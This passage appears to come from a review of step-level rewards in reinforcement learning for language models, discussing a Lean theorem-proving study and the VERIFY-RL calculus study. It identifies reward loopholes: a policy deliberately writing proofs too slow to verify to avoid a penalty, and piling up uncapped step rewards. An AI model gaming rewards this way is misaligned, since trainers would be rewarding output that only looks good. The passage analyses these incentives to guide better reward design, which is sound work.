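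The time limit creates a smaller loophole. If Lean cannot check a proof within 15 seconds, every tactic in it scores 0, which is better than −0.05. In a group where every proof fails, the policy would do best to write one too slow to check. The paper does not report this behaviour either. Penalising timeouts would remove the incentive.

Kim and Yun compare their scores to potential-based shaping but claim no guarantee. They construct a potential backwards from the end of each proof, so the starting state's potential depends on how that proof turned out and doesn't cancel when the trainer compares proofs of the same theorem.

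### When exact step checks add little

Calculus also allows exact checks. In *VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), small models learned to differentiate nested expressions such as sin(cos(x²)), and a computer algebra program checked their answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned 0.1. The researchers then added rewards of 0.2 for naming the right calculus rule, 0.3 for using the solution to a simpler subproblem, and 0.1 for each correct intermediate step.

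For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the step rewards raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and all three additions together raised it by 1.0, from 78.6% to 79.6%. The test set had 100 problems, so 0.4 points is less than one problem. The order of the training problems had a much larger effect. Training from easy to hard gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for a random order and 64.8% for hard to easy.

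Unless the trainer capped the total step reward, ten small correct steps would also earn as much as a correct answer. Qasim and colleagues do not report that the model exploited this loophole.

Step rewards probably had little to add on these problems. Before training, the model already solved 57% of the test problems and 32% of the hardest ones. Even at a 32% success rate, about 78% of groups of four attempts contain both a success and a failure, so the binary reward already gave a signal most of the time.
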